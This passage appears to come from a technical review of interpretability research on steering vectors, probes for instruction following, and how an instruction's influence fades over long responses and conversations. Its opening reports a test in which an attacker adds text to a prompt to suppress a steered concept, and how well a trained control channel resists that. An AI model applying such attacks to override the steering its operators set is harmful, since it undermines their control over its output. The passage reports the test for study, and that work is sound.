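where H is the remaining uncertainty about the segment. Castillo and colleagues also spliced documents together to make the preceding text less informative, which increases the reward for using the channel. When no one is steering, the model predicts its own signal for the next segment. To steer, they blend this prediction with a vector for the desired concept.

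They tested this on AxBench concepts, with an attacker adding text to the prompt to suppress each concept. In one such attack, the 3B model kept 92% of its original concept score, while Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, steered by an ordinary prompt, kept 26%. A comparison of two smaller models is more informative because they had the same training data and recipe and were nearly the same size, about 400 million parameters. Under several attacks, the model with the channel scored between 1.25 and 1.50 out of 2 for the concept, while the best method on the ordinary model scored at most 0.83. The channel doesn't protect against someone with access to the activations, since vectors added directly to the residual stream weakened its steering about as much as other methods.

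These experiments show that training can make the output depend on a control signal when using the signal helps the model meet the training objective. They don't show how an ordinary model comes to use a direction it happens to represent. They also don't fully separate pretraining from post-training, because Castillo and colleagues fine-tuned Mancelle before testing it, partly on 140 million tokens of steered conversations.

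### Isolating the effect of post-training

A comparison of base and post-trained models should start from what steering adds in each, rather than from the steered scores. If S(m, v) is the score of model m with vector v, and S(m, 0) its score without steering, then

effect = [S(post, v) − S(post, 0)] − [S(base, v) − S(base, 0)]

In Xu's tests, steering raised the post-trained Gemma-2-9B's score from 3.22 to 3.94, a gain of 0.72. The base model scored 1.36 with steering. Its score without steering is missing, but the lowest possible rating is 1, so it gained at most 0.36. Post-training therefore increased the gain from steering by at least 0.36. This supports Xu's view, though that minimum is much smaller than the 2.54-point gap in the direct comparison. For Qwen-2.5-14B, steering raised the post-trained model's score by 0.80. If the base model scored 2.9 without steering, post-training increased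 the gain by 0.65, a substantial effect even though Xu finds almost no gap for this model.

The score should also be one that a base model can achieve without following instructions. Researchers could use teacher forcing to feed the base and post-trained models the opening of the same explanation, without a chat template, and compare the probabilities of an analogical and a literal continuation. They would need to test each model's vector in both models, as Ward and colleagues did, with strengths matched relative to the residual stream and random vectors for comparison.

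Even then, extra training of any kind could cause a difference. To rule this out, researchers could make several copies of one base checkpoint and train some on instructions and responses, and others on the same amount of ordinary text. This would reverse the design used by She and colleagues, who held the fine-tuning constant and varied the pretraining. If steering gains were as large in the copies trained on ordinary text as in those trained on instructions, instruction exposure would not be the likely cause. To test Xu's explanation, researchers would also have to pretrain otherwise identical models with different shares of instruction data. If steering gains rose with that share before any post-training, instruction exposure would be the likely cause.

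## Whether one signal covers all instruction following

Each steering vector described so far controls one behaviour, such as explaining by analogy or writing in lowercase, and Stolfo and colleagues needed a separate vector for every constraint. A model might also have one signal for complying with requests of any kind. If so, researchers could read that signal to predict failures on any prompt, or strengthen it to improve compliance in general.

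Two groups have used probes to look for a single signal behind instruction following, and their conclusions seem to conflict. Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs know internally when they follow or do not follow instructions?*, report a direction that predicts whether a model will comply before it writes anything. Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026), in *How LLMs Follow Instructions*, argue that models coordinate many separate skills without a common mechanism and don't plan compliance in advance.

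### A direction that predicts compliance

Heo and colleagues tested four chat models: Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B, Mistral 7B and Phi-3 Mini. They used a simplified version of IFEval that separates the task, such as writing a resume, from the instruction attached to it, such as a ban on certain words. Each model wrote its own responses, and a program checked whether they followed the instruction. The researchers then trained a linear probe to predict the result from the model's state at the end of the prompt. The probe learned a direction D, which they call the instruction-following dimension.

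The probe worked on tasks it hadn't seen in training, but not on new types of instruction. Heo and colleagues suggest that each type may have its own geometry inside the model. Their result supports at most one signal per type of instruction, so the name they gave the direction is too broad.

To test whether D affects the output, they added a multiple of it to the last layer's state before the response began. They compared this with adding a random direction:

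| Model | Success, unchanged | Success, random direction | Success, D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.74 |

D raised success by 2 to 6 percentage points without lowering response quality. The gap between D and random directions is larger, partly because random directions made results worse. Heo and colleagues also computed D from the prompts they tested it on. When they held out 30% of the prompts for testing, the results were similar but slightly worse.

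This experiment is limited because it changes the model's state at the last layer. No layer follows, so later tokens can't attend to the changed state. A change at the end of the prompt can directly affect only the first token of the response, and any further effect has to come through that token. This could still help the model follow the instruction, for example if it skips an introduction that would have broken the rule. But the experiment provides little evidence about whether D guides the rest of the response.

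Heo and colleagues then asked what D represents. They took 20 prompts that forbid certain words and wrote versions that changed the task's familiarity, the instruction's difficulty or the phrasing. In both Llama models, rephrasing moved the state along D more than the other changes did. They think this helps explain why rewording a prompt can improve compliance even when its content stays the same. Alternatively, D may partly detect wording that happens to go with success.

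A classifier that sees only features of the prompt's text would help tell these apart. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) makes this comparison for factual questions. Hidden states predicted whether an answer would be correct at most about 3 percentage points better than prompt features did, a difference within the noise. The paper points out that a model need not represent whether its answer is correct, since that depends on the outside world, whereas refusing is the model's own decision. Compliance falls somewhere in between, because a model can decide to write a five-word sentence and still miscount.

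### Nine tasks and a general probe

Rocchetti and Ferrara used more varied instructions and three instruction-tuned models: Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 0.5B. For each of nine tasks, they trained specialist probes to tell correct responses from incorrect ones. They also trained general probes on all nine tasks together. The table gives accuracy averaged over all probe types, layers and token positions; chance is 0.5. The specialist mean is the average of the nine rows above it.

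| Task | Gemma | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact number of characters | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Avoid a word | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Valid JSON | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Exact number of words | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Formal or informal | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| Include a word | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Toxic or non-toxic | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Positive or negative | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Topic | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
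| Specialist mean | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| General probe | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.63 |

The general probe is 4 to 8 points below the specialists' average. Rocchetti and Ferrara count this as evidence against a universal mechanism, but a probe that has to handle nine tasks at once would probably do somewhat worse even if the model had a common signal. Equally, a high score wouldn't have proved that such a signal exists. Llama's activations have 4,096 dimensions, which leaves room for nine unrelated directions, and a linear probe can simply add them up:

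w = w₁ + w₂ + … + w₉

If each task affects only its own direction, this sum classifies all nine tasks without any shared representation.

Testing a specialist probe on the other tasks avoids this problem. The probes mostly transferred poorly, with exceptions among related tasks. Llama's topic probe, for example, reached 0.78 to 0.87 on sentiment and on avoiding a word. The weak transfer agrees with the results of Heo and colleagues, whose probe also failed on new types of instruction.

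Weak transfer shows that the probes learned different things, but the model could still have a common signal that they missed. A probe uses whatever separates its training examples most easily. In Rocchetti and Ferrara's example of incorrect JSON, the curly brackets are missing, so a probe could spot the error without any information about the instruction. That probe would fail on sentiment even if the model represents compliance in general. The results by layer fit this explanation. Probes for JSON, avoided words and the two counting tasks exceeded 0.9 within the first few layers, where a model has done little processing beyond the words themselves. Probes for topic, tone and formality peaked later.

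### Removing one task's information from another

Rocchetti and Ferrara also tested whether tasks share information by removing what one task's probe uses and checking whether another task's probe still works. They used iterative nullspace projection, which repeats a simple procedure:

1. Train a linear classifier on the activations for one task, say topic. Its weights form a direction.
2. Remove that direction from every activation, as Xu removed word directions from the analogy vector.
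3. Train a new classifier on what is left, and remove its direction too.
4. Stop when a new classifier scores below 0.55.

Suppose an activation is (3, 1, 2) and the first classifier uses only the first number. The projection sets that number to zero, leaving (0, 1, 2). If the next classifier uses only the second number, the next projection leaves (0, 0, 2). If no linear classifier can now identify the topic, the third axis is the nullspace. The first two axes form the rowspace, which contains the information the procedure removed.

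The researchers then projected the activations for another task, say sentiment, onto the topic nullspace and tested the sentiment probe on the result. They measured the damage as a share of the probe's advantage over chance:

drop = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − 0.5)

A fall from 0.90 to 0.70 gives 0.20 / 0.40 = 0.5, which means that the probe lost half of its advantage.

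For most pairs of tasks, removing one task's information hardly affected the other's probe, and the effects that did appear were often one-way. In Llama, the topic probe depended on information from the sentiment and word-avoidance tasks. In Gemma, the topic and word-count probes depended on several other tasks. Removing the general probe's information barely affected most specialist probes. Rocchetti and Ferrara conclude that the tasks have sparse causal dependencies rather than a common basis.

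But the method measures the accuracy of probes, not the model's behaviour. The researchers changed recorded activations and gave them to a classifier, without running the model from the changed state. A large drop in accuracy therefore shows that two probes use overlapping directions, but not that the model would drift off topic without those directions.

Small drops are also hard to interpret, because a specialist probe can still perform well after a common signal is removed if it also uses task-specific clues. The best probes for two tasks can also come from different layers, where the same information may lie in different directions. Rocchetti and Ferrara acknowledge that this may add noise, though they consider the main directions stable enough to compare.

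The researchers also checked whether the directions respond to instructions or to language in general. They projected activations onto each task's rowspace and measured the length of the result, both for responses to instructions and for open-ended text such as "What a beautiful". In Llama, open-ended text gave values near zero for nearly all tasks except topic and toxicity. In Qwen, it often gave higher values than responses to instructions, for example on character counts and JSON. Gemma was in between. Llama's directions therefore seem more specific to instructions, but the open-ended text also had no chat template, so the contrast may partly reflect the format. The length also depends on how large the activations are overall, and it doesn't show which side of the probe's boundary they fall on.

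### Chance before the response

The studies appear to conflict most clearly on when the compliance signal emerges. Rocchetti and Ferrara's probes had an accuracy near 0.5 on the template tokens between the prompt and the response. Accuracy rose sharply once the response began, stayed between 0.85 and 0.95 throughout, and peaked at the end-of-response token. They conclude that models monitor their compliance while writing rather than planning it, possibly with a final check. Heo and colleagues, however, could predict compliance from the model's internal state before the response began.

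The appendix to *How LLMs Follow Instructions* explains the difference. Rocchetti and Ferrara used a fixed collection of responses generated by four language models, and added sentences from websites, news, reviews and online comments. Each model under study then processed a prompt and a ready-made response in a single pass, a method called teacher forcing. The researchers created incorrect examples by swapping responses between prompts. For example, a sentence that correctly answered a request for 20 words became an incorrect answer to a request for five.

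Suppose the request for five words appears once with a five-word sentence and once with the 20-word one. Because attention can't look ahead, the model's state before the response is identical in both cases, while the labels are opposite. If half of the responses to each prompt are correct, and a probe answers "correct" for a share q of them, its expected accuracy is

0.5 · q + 0.5 · (1 − q) = 0.5

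No probe can do better. Even a model that had planned its whole response would give the same result, because the text that follows isn't the response it planned. The result therefore can't show that the model doesn't plan.

Both findings can be true because the probes measure different things. Heo and colleagues' probe predicts whether the model will succeed on a prompt, which depends partly on the state the probe reads. Rocchetti and Ferrara's probes detect whether a given text fits a given prompt, which is impossible before the text appears. They observed what they call monitoring while the model read someone else's text. A model may well do the same with its own text, but the experiment doesn't test this.

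The design also affects the averages in the table. If the positions before, during and at the end of the response count equally, a third of each score comes from the position before the response, where a probe can score no higher than 0.5. Excluding that position changes a score of m to (3m − 0.5) / 2. The general probe then reaches about 0.77 in Gemma, 0.83 in Llama and 0.70 in Qwen. The character-count probes reach about 1.0 in Gemma and Qwen, which is suspiciously high, because halfway through a ready-made text a model has no way to predict whether it will end after exactly 100 characters. Either most of these activations come from near the end, or the texts differ in ways that reveal the answer earlier. For example, a 280-character sentence from a website probably differs from a 30-character one even in its first few words.

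Other experiments with models' own responses support Heo and colleagues' finding about when the signal appears. *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (2025) reports that probes on the prompt can predict the length, content and behaviour of the response, and do so better in fine-tuned models than in base models. *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (2025) uses such predictions as early warnings that a model will fail to follow a format.

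Successful prediction still doesn't prove that a model has a plan. A request for a story usually leads to a longer response than a request for a date, so a probe could predict length from the request alone. Random sampling also limits what a probe can predict from the model's state before the response. If a model complies with a prompt in seven out of ten attempts, that state is the same each time, so no probe can be right in more than 70% of them.

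### Commanding and recording

The disagreement shows that "a signal for instruction following" can mean either a signal that makes the model write what the instruction asks for or one that represents how much of it the text has already done. If the instruction is "write exactly three bullet points", the first might represent "three" and the second "two so far". A probe could read both from the activations.

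Chen and Wan (2023) had found a likely recording signal before either of these papers. In *Evaluating, Understanding, and Improving Constrained Text Generation for Large Language Models*, they asked four chat models of about 7 billion parameters to write sentences with up to five given keywords. They labelled each token of the response with the number of keywords used so far. For the keywords "head", "shave", "chair" and "sit", the count in "She sat in the chair and he shaved her head" starts at 0 and rises to 1 at "sat", 2 at "chair", 3 at "shaved" and 4 at "head". A linear probe on the last layer predicted this number with a correlation of 0.85 to 0.90 and an average error of 0.53 to 0.68 keywords. Chen and Wan call the information the probe reads a constraint completion state.

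The keyword count rises as a sentence gets longer, so a probe that detected only the position in the sentence would also do fairly well. A good internal record of the count doesn't seem to produce good compliance either. The probe worked best on Falcon, which included all the keywords in only 55% of its sentences, the lowest share of the models tested. It was somewhat less accurate on Llama 2, which succeeded 82% of the time.

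Changing how the models processed the instruction did improve compliance. Chen and Wan noticed that the next token depended much more on the text already written than on the keywords in the prompt. When they increased attention to the keywords, the success rate rose from 82% to 89% in Llama 2 and from 80% to 89% in Mistral. This shows that the path from the instruction to the output was a weak point, though it doesn't identify a signal that controls compliance.

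Word limits test more directly whether a better record is enough. *LARFT* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2026) trained four instruct models to count the words in a text, which hardly changed how well they kept to a requested length. On a scale where higher is better, Llama-3.2-3B went from 40.9 to 40.7 and Qwen2.5-3B from 46.0 to 46.8. But when the researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward responses of the right length, the models that had learned to count scored an average of 3.93 points higher than models given only the reinforcement learning. Learning to count seems to help once training also teaches a model to act on the count.

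Zhang and colleagues also probed Qwen2.5-7B for the final length of its response. At the last token, when the response is complete, the probe worked from layer 2 onwards. At the first token of the response, it worked only from about layer 10, and they interpret this early signal as planning. The first-token result was strongest after training with their method. But that training also made responses match the requested length more closely, so a probe that only detected the requested length in the prompt would have improved too.

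A model's record of its response so far can also help control what it writes next. To stop after the third bullet point, a model has to compare how many it has written with how many the user wants. Researchers could test this by changing the internal count from two to three while leaving the text unchanged. If the model then stops early, the count affects its behaviour. Rocchetti and Ferrara's probes can't show whether a record has this effect. Their accuracy would rise during a response, and peak at its end, even if the model only recorded whether the text matched the request, without using that record.

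### A common structure with different parts

One signal for everything and separate skills for each task aren't the only options. Models could process different instructions in the same stages but use partly different components. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, found evidence for this by copying weights instead of activations. They took pairs of base and instruct models, mainly Llama-3.2-3B, and six IFEval constraints, including text in capitals, text without commas and a title. For each constraint they computed a steering vector. Then they gave the base model a prompt, replaced the weights of one attention head or neuron with those of the instruct model, and measured how much closer this brought the base model to the instruct model:

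effect = (F(patched base) − F(base)) / (F(instruct) − F(base))

where F is the similarity between the model's state and the steering vector. An effect of 0 means that the new weights did nothing, and 1 means that they closed the whole gap.

The overall pattern was similar for all six constraints. Neurons in early layers seemed to supply the signal, attention heads in the middle layers combined it and passed it on, and later neurons turned it into text. But the most important heads and neurons overlapped little between constraints. When Sun and colleagues transferred the 2,000 most important early neurons for one constraint and tested the model on all six, the model usually improved most on the constraint they had selected the neurons for. It often improved on the others too, but less.

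These results come from changing the model and observing the consequences, so they are better evidence than probe accuracy that instructions share some mechanisms but not all. Part of the specialisation may still come from how the researchers selected the neurons. They chose each set for its effect on one constraint's vector, so it would tend to work best on that constraint even if the constraints shared many mechanisms.

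The six constraints are also a favourable sample, because Sun and colleagues left out the rest of IFEval, for which the steering vectors were too weak. All six concern the form of a text, so the common structure may not extend to the instructions about topic, sentiment and tone that Rocchetti and Ferrara tested.

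## How an instruction's influence fades as the response grows

An instruction's influence can fade as the text grows, even though the prompt stays in the key-value cache and the model never loses access to it. This matters for instructions that apply throughout. "Answer in Spanish" applies to the five-hundredth token of a reply as much as to the first, and a system prompt applies to every reply in a conversation.

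### Instruction drift in conversations

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, gave two copies of a chatbot different system prompts and let them talk to each other for eight rounds. One copy might have to speak French, and the other always sound joyful. To test a copy in a given round, the researchers replaced the latest message to it with a prepared question. A short program then scored the answer, for instance by estimating how likely it was to be in French. Across 200 conversations, LLaMA2-chat-70B gradually stopped following its own system prompt as the rounds went on and began to follow its partner's, which it had never seen.

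Li and colleagues suspected that the model was paying less attention to its system prompt. In 12 conversations with a smaller model, LLaMA2-7B, they added up the attention weights that one head placed on the system prompt's tokens. The total stayed roughly flat within each reply and dropped sharply between replies. If the head had spread its attention evenly over all tokens, the total would have declined within each reply too.

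As the researchers point out, this shows only that drift and falling attention occur together. They also tried raising attention to the system prompt with a method called split-softmax, which replaces the prompt's share of attention, π, with πᵏ, where k is between 0 and 1. With k = 0.5, a share of 0.04 becomes 0.2. The method kept LLaMA2-chat-70B closer to its instructions but somewhat reduced its accuracy on a test of general knowledge. Repeating the system prompt worked better in later rounds. Extra attention could help even if the drift has another cause, such as the growing amount of text in the partner's style.

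Newer models drift too. Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, had GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open models play a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. Every four turns, four language models rated the student's symptoms on a scale from 0 to 54. In the 200 conversations without any intervention, the average rating fell from 27.5 at turn 4 to 7.6 at turn 28. Some of this decline may come from the subject matter, since a student who has already told the story of the lost homework has less reason to bring it up again. But repeating the full description of the student slowed the later decline by 35–38%, and short instructions about the particular symptoms that had faded slowed it by 87%. The models could evidently have kept up the role for longer than they did. (Researchers can also follow such drift inside the network, along the Assistant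 Axis, the direction that separates a model's default persona from other roles.)

A model can drift from an instruction without losing it. *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 38 research briefs with hard constraints, in which models also have to restate the brief after each of the first five turns. Models often broke constraints they could still restate, at a rate above 50% in four of seven models according to one judge and in six according to another. We would expect this if the prompt remains readable in the cache. A direct question about the brief leads attention heads to read it, while a request for a better experiment may not.

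Repeating an instruction can also restore its influence. In an example from *Drift No More?* (2025), LLaMA-3.1-8B began to exceed its word limit as conflicting style requests accumulated, but returned to the limit as soon as a message restated the rules. Steering has an advantage here because it is applied at every token. *DIAL* (2026) compares prompting with a trained form of steering. When only the first turn specified a concept, steering preserved it better over later turns than the prompt did. When every user message repeated the prompt, adding steering still raised the concept score at turn ten from 1.27 to 1.62.

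All these studies measure behaviour in conversations where the text keeps changing. Researchers have to hold the text constant to find out how much of the prompt's influence remains inside the network.

### The prompt offset

Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, did this with teacher forcing. The same human-written text follows two different prompts, and the prompt offset at token t is

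offset(t) = h(prompt B, text up to t) − h(prompt A, text up to t)

The main experiments used 400 pairs of prompts of four kinds: a sentence and a copy with one word changed, a sentence and its paraphrase, an English sentence and its French translation, and two unrelated sentences. Eight passages from Wikipedia followed each pair. Xiang averaged the offset over these passages, which keeps the part that is the same whatever the text says, and found that its size shrinks roughly as a power of the distance from the prompt:

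size of offset ∝ t^(−a)

A larger exponent a means faster fading. The table gives the exponents for two families of open models. The last column shows how much of the offset at token 16 remains at token 1,024, calculated from the last layer's exponent.

| Model | a, layer 1 | a, last layer | Offset left at token 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160m, untrained | 0.73 | 0.36 | 22% |
| Pythia-160m, trained | 0.97 | 0.66 | 6% |
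| Pythia-1b, untrained | 0.73 | 0.33 | 25% |
| Pythia-1b, trained | 0.87 | 0.58 | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, untrained | 0.63 | 0.18 | 47% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, trained | 0.74 | 0.58 | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained | 0.95 | 0.55 | 10% |

In the deeper layers, a is about 0.55 to 0.7 in trained models and 0.2 to 0.5 in untrained ones, whose weights are still random. With a = 0.6, the calculation is

(1,024 / 16)^(−0.6) = 64^(−0.6) ≈ 0.08

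so about 8% of the offset remains.

Some fading is almost inevitable because the prompt makes up less and less of the context as the response grows, an effect Xiang calls dilution. If a head attends evenly to all tokens, a prompt of P tokens receives P / (P + t) of its attention after t response tokens. For a 30-token prompt, this is 30/46, or 65%, at token 16 and 30/1,054, or 3%, at token 1,024. A power law through these two points has an exponent of 0.75, close to the 0.73 that Xiang measured in the first layer of untrained Pythia models, where attention is nearly even.

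The rate of fading hardly depends on how different the prompts are. In the last layer of the trained Pythia-160m, *a* was 0.70 for unrelated sentences and 0.69 for sentences that differed in one word, although the unrelated sentences left a larger initial offset.

Averaging over passages makes the fading look somewhat faster than it is. If the offset kept its size but its direction depended on the text, the average over eight passages would shrink even though every run still contained a trace of the prompt. When Xiang measured the size of the offset in each run before averaging, the exponents in the deeper layers of Pythia-160m fell from 0.58–0.67 to 0.52–0.57. A probe that measures along one fixed direction would therefore stop detecting the prompt before its trace disappears from the network.

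The measurements also average over 16 tokens at a time. Heyman and Vandeputte found that the offset produced by a prompt asking for sycophancy is large at some tokens and almost zero at others. An instruction that matters at only one token in fifty could therefore produce a small average offset and still change the reply where it should.

### The direct path and the relay path

Information from the prompt can reach the thousandth token in two ways. The token can attend to the prompt itself (the direct path) or to earlier tokens of the text whose states already contain information from the prompt (the relay path). Each head's output is a sum over the tokens it attends to, so Xiang could split the sum into these two parts and track them separately. Only the direct path exists in layer 1, because the states of the text's tokens are still identical in both runs when they enter that layer.

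In untrained networks, nearly all of the late offset comes through relay (97% in the last layer of Pythia-160m). The direct part fades with an exponent of 0.68, but the relayed part hardly fades (0.01). Random weights mix information indiscriminately, so each new token picks up a little of the prompt from all the tokens before it.

Training weakens the relay early. Between steps 128 and 512 of 143,000, the exponent in the last layer of Pythia-160m rose from 0.41 to 0.68, and attention in all but the first layer became much more selective. A likely reason is that an old sentence does little to help predict the next words once the subject has changed. Consistent with this, the prompt's influence on the deeper layers of trained models faded more slowly when Xiang shuffled the text's sentences, so that less of the recent text was relevant.

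In fully trained models, researchers can no longer say how much each path contributes. In the deeper layers of Pythia-160m, the direct part fades with an exponent of about 0.4 and the relayed part with an exponent of about 0.2, but their sum fades with an exponent above 0.6. This can happen because the two parts point in partly opposite directions. For example, if the direct part is 10 and the relayed part is −3 at token 16, their sum is 7. By token 1,024 the parts have shrunk to 1.9 and −1.3, so their sum is 0.6, and it has shrunk by over 90%, more than either part.

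This is relevant to whether the model maintains a control state as it responds. If later tokens read that state from earlier response tokens, it would be relayed through the response. In these models, the relayed influence does persist, but it partly cancels the influence that comes directly from the prompt. Its size alone is therefore not enough to conclude that it sustains the prompt's influence.

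### Why the theorem says nothing at these lengths

The paper's title refers to physics, where a black hole "has no hair" because it keeps only a few properties of the matter that formed it. Xiang proves a similar limit for transformers:

size of offset ≤ C · P · (L + ln t)^(L−1) / t

where P is the length of the prompt, L the number of layers and C a constant that depends on the network. For a long enough text, the offset must therefore fade almost as fast as 1/t. The proof makes only mild assumptions about the network's activations and none about its training, so it would cover most chat models as well.

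But "long enough" is far beyond any real text. The proof relies on a limit on the share of attention the prompt can receive:

share ≤ P · e^Δ / t

where Δ is the gap between a token's highest and lowest attention scores. In an untrained network Δ is about 2. In the first few layers of the trained Pythia-160m it is typically 17 or 18, and in deeper layers much larger. For a 30-token prompt at token 1,024, a gap of 17 gives

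30 · e¹⁷ / 1,024 ≈ 700,000

The theorem's upper limit on the share would drop below 1 only after about 700 million tokens, and this model's context window holds 2,048. Since a share can never exceed 1, the limit rules nothing out within that window. The exponents of trained models are therefore measurements that the theorem doesn't predict or contradict.

The theorem also concerns the prompt's influence on the next token once the preceding text is fixed. It doesn't rule out small effects that add up over a long reply, such as a prompt making French slightly more likely at every step.

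### What survives in the model's own text

Xiang tested how much of a prompt's influence remains when a model writes freely by having Qwen2.5-0.5B and Pythia-160m continue the opening lines of three scenes. He used a simple classifier to predict, from word counts in a short stretch of the output, which of two prompts the text had followed. After 512 tokens, the classifier could no longer distinguish prompts that differed by one word, in phrasing or in genre, but it could still distinguish prompts in different languages, with an accuracy of 0.81 for Qwen and 0.84 for Pythia (chance is 0.5).

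Yet when both runs had to process the same English text, the offset between an English and a French prompt faded about as fast as the others. The output language therefore seems to persist because of the text already written. This persistence is fragile, since in each scene between 4 and 11 of Qwen's 32 continuations switched language, mostly to Chinese. Three scenes are a small sample, and word counts would miss subtler traces, such as a plot that still depends on the opening line.

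### Boosting attention to the prompt

If dilution causes the fading, compensating for it should stop the fading. Xiang tested this by adding

s · log((P + t) / P)

to the attention score that each new token gives to each prompt token. This leaves the cached keys and values unchanged, unlike interventions on the cache itself. Because a softmax exponentiates the scores, adding log x to a score multiplies the weight by x before the weights are rescaled to sum to one. At full strength (s = 1) and with otherwise even attention, the share of a 30-token prompt then falls only from about 74% at token 16 to about half at token 1,024.

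A placebo gave the same boost to an equally long stretch of text right after the prompt. The table shows the results for the trained Pythia-160m. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so an increase means the boost made the model's predictions worse.

| Boost | a, last layer | Change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | none |
| Prompt, s = 0.5 | 0.48 | +2.6% |
| Placebo, s = 0.5 | 0.63 | +1.3% |
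| Prompt, s = 1 | 0.25 | +16.1% |
| Placebo, s = 1 | 0.53 | +10.3% |

Boosting the prompt slows the fading much more than the placebo does, so the slowing isn't just a side effect of disturbing the network. The placebo also slows the fading somewhat, probably because the tokens right after the prompt have absorbed part of the prompt. Fitting the boost to each head separately stopped the fading but raised perplexity by at least 140%. This is good evidence that fading depends on dilution in these networks, although a network with such high perplexity is no longer working normally.

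Xiang then tested whether a boost also helps models follow an instruction. Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct received the system prompt "answer only in French" and had to write 2,048 tokens. Without a boost, 31% of its outputs were entirely in French, compared with 94% at s = 0.5. The 1.5B version started at 84% and reached 94–100%, but a constant boost of the same average strength worked just as well for this larger model. More attention to the instruction helps, and it doesn't seem to matter whether the boost grows with the text to offset dilution.

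As a side effect, the boost raised the share of the 1.5B model's outputs that talked about the instruction in their second half from 19% to 56–69%. Much of this talk was filler, because the model had to keep writing after its story had ended. In eight-turn conversations with replies of natural length, the boost didn't increase such talk in later turns, but it also helped less. At the higher of two strengths, 29 of 32 conversations stayed entirely in French, compared with 25 without a boost, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

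### Attention as a measure of fading

Since attention to the prompt is easy to record, it is tempting to use it as a warning sign. Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers*, combine it with two other signals in a "Fatigue Index":

fatigue = 0.40 · (lack of attention to the prompt) + 0.35 · (abnormal entropy) + 0.25 · (drift)

Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. Drift is the distance between the current hidden state and the one at the last prompt token. Marwah and colleagues stress that the name is only an analogy.

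The index scored about 0.98 at detecting highly repetitive outputs, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Attention contributed nothing to this. It scored 0.31 on its own, because outputs with less attention to the prompt tended to be less repetitive. Marwah and colleagues still gave attention the largest weight because they consider it the most direct sign of instruction following, but they didn't test that assumption. They also say the index isn't a measure of instruction drift. The outputs were at most 120 tokens long.

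Drift is also an imperfect sign of forgetting, because each token has its own embedding. The state at "marea" will differ from the state at the end of the prompt even if the model follows the instruction perfectly.

Attention weights are a poor proxy for information flow. Xiang found that attention to the prompt predicted how fast the offset fades only during a short phase early in training. Before that phase, attention weights don't capture the information that arrives by relay. After it, they mostly reflect attention sinks, tokens such as the first one in the context that attract a lot of attention but carry nothing specific to the prompt. A head can therefore put much of its attention on the prompt without picking up any information about the instruction. The same objection applies to the single head that Li and colleagues tracked in LLaMA2-7B.

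### Descriptions and instructions

Xiang measured the prompt offset only in models that had not been through post-training. The Qwen Instruct models appear only in the tests with French, which measure behaviour. Xiang notes that the system prompt's influence may fade at a different rate in a model trained on dialogue.

Most of Xiang's prompts were descriptive sentences, such as "The old fisherman pulled his red boat onto the beach and", which was paired with a version in which the boat is blue. A Wikipedia passage on another subject then followed. A model that predicts text well should stop using the boat's colour in its predictions, whereas an instruction to avoid commas remains relevant whatever the subject. The exponents therefore show how fast the influence of background information fades in base models, and they shouldn't be read as the rate at which assistants stop following instructions.

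Marklová, Milička and colleagues (2026), in *Production and Perception in LLMs*, come closer to studying instructions. They had models write the first 100 tokens of poems about 1,089 animals and pairs of animals. They then fed each poem back to the model after two other prompts, one asking for the same poem in different words and one asking the model to rate the poem, and recorded how much each token's probability changed.

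In the base model Llama-3.1-8B, the request to rate the poem changed the probabilities more than three times as much as the rewording did. Its effect faded quickly, from an average change of 0.041 at token 10 to 0.020 at token 100 on the fitted curve. Mistral-7B-Instruct behaved similarly. But in the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5-7B, the effects of the two prompts didn't converge as the poem went on, which suggests that the difference between writing and rating would persist.

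This is only weak evidence that instructions last longer in some post-trained models. Marklová and colleagues didn't test the base versions of Gemma and Qwen, so the difference may come from the model family rather than from post-training. A curve fitted to 100 tokens is also a poor guide to the effect at token 1,000. Even for Llama, the effect could settle anywhere between zero and 0.017, which is close to its value at token 100. Probabilities are an indirect measure too, since they can become more alike just because the next word gets easier to guess.

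### An instruction that leaves no trace in the text

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) instructed a model to copy a given sentence and to think about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", while writing it. A second version of the prompt instructed the model not to think about aquariums. The output should be the same sentence either way, so any difference in the activations at its tokens must come from the instruction.

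To measure how strongly the model represented the word, Lindsey used a concept vector, which is the activation after "Tell me about aquariums" minus the average activation for other words. In all nine Claude models tested, the cosine similarity between this vector and the activations was higher on average when the prompt said to think about the word than when it said not to. Even when the prompt said not to, the similarity in most models was above a baseline measured with vectors for unrelated words. The gap between the two prompts appeared mostly in the second half of the layers.

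Both prompts contain the word, so mentioning it can't explain the gap. The difference between positive and negative wording might, so Lindsey tested pairs such as "I often think about aquariums" and "I don't often think about aquariums". In Claude Opus 4.1, these pairs produced a much smaller gap or none. An indirect incentive, such as a reward for thinking about the word, worked about as well as the direct instruction.

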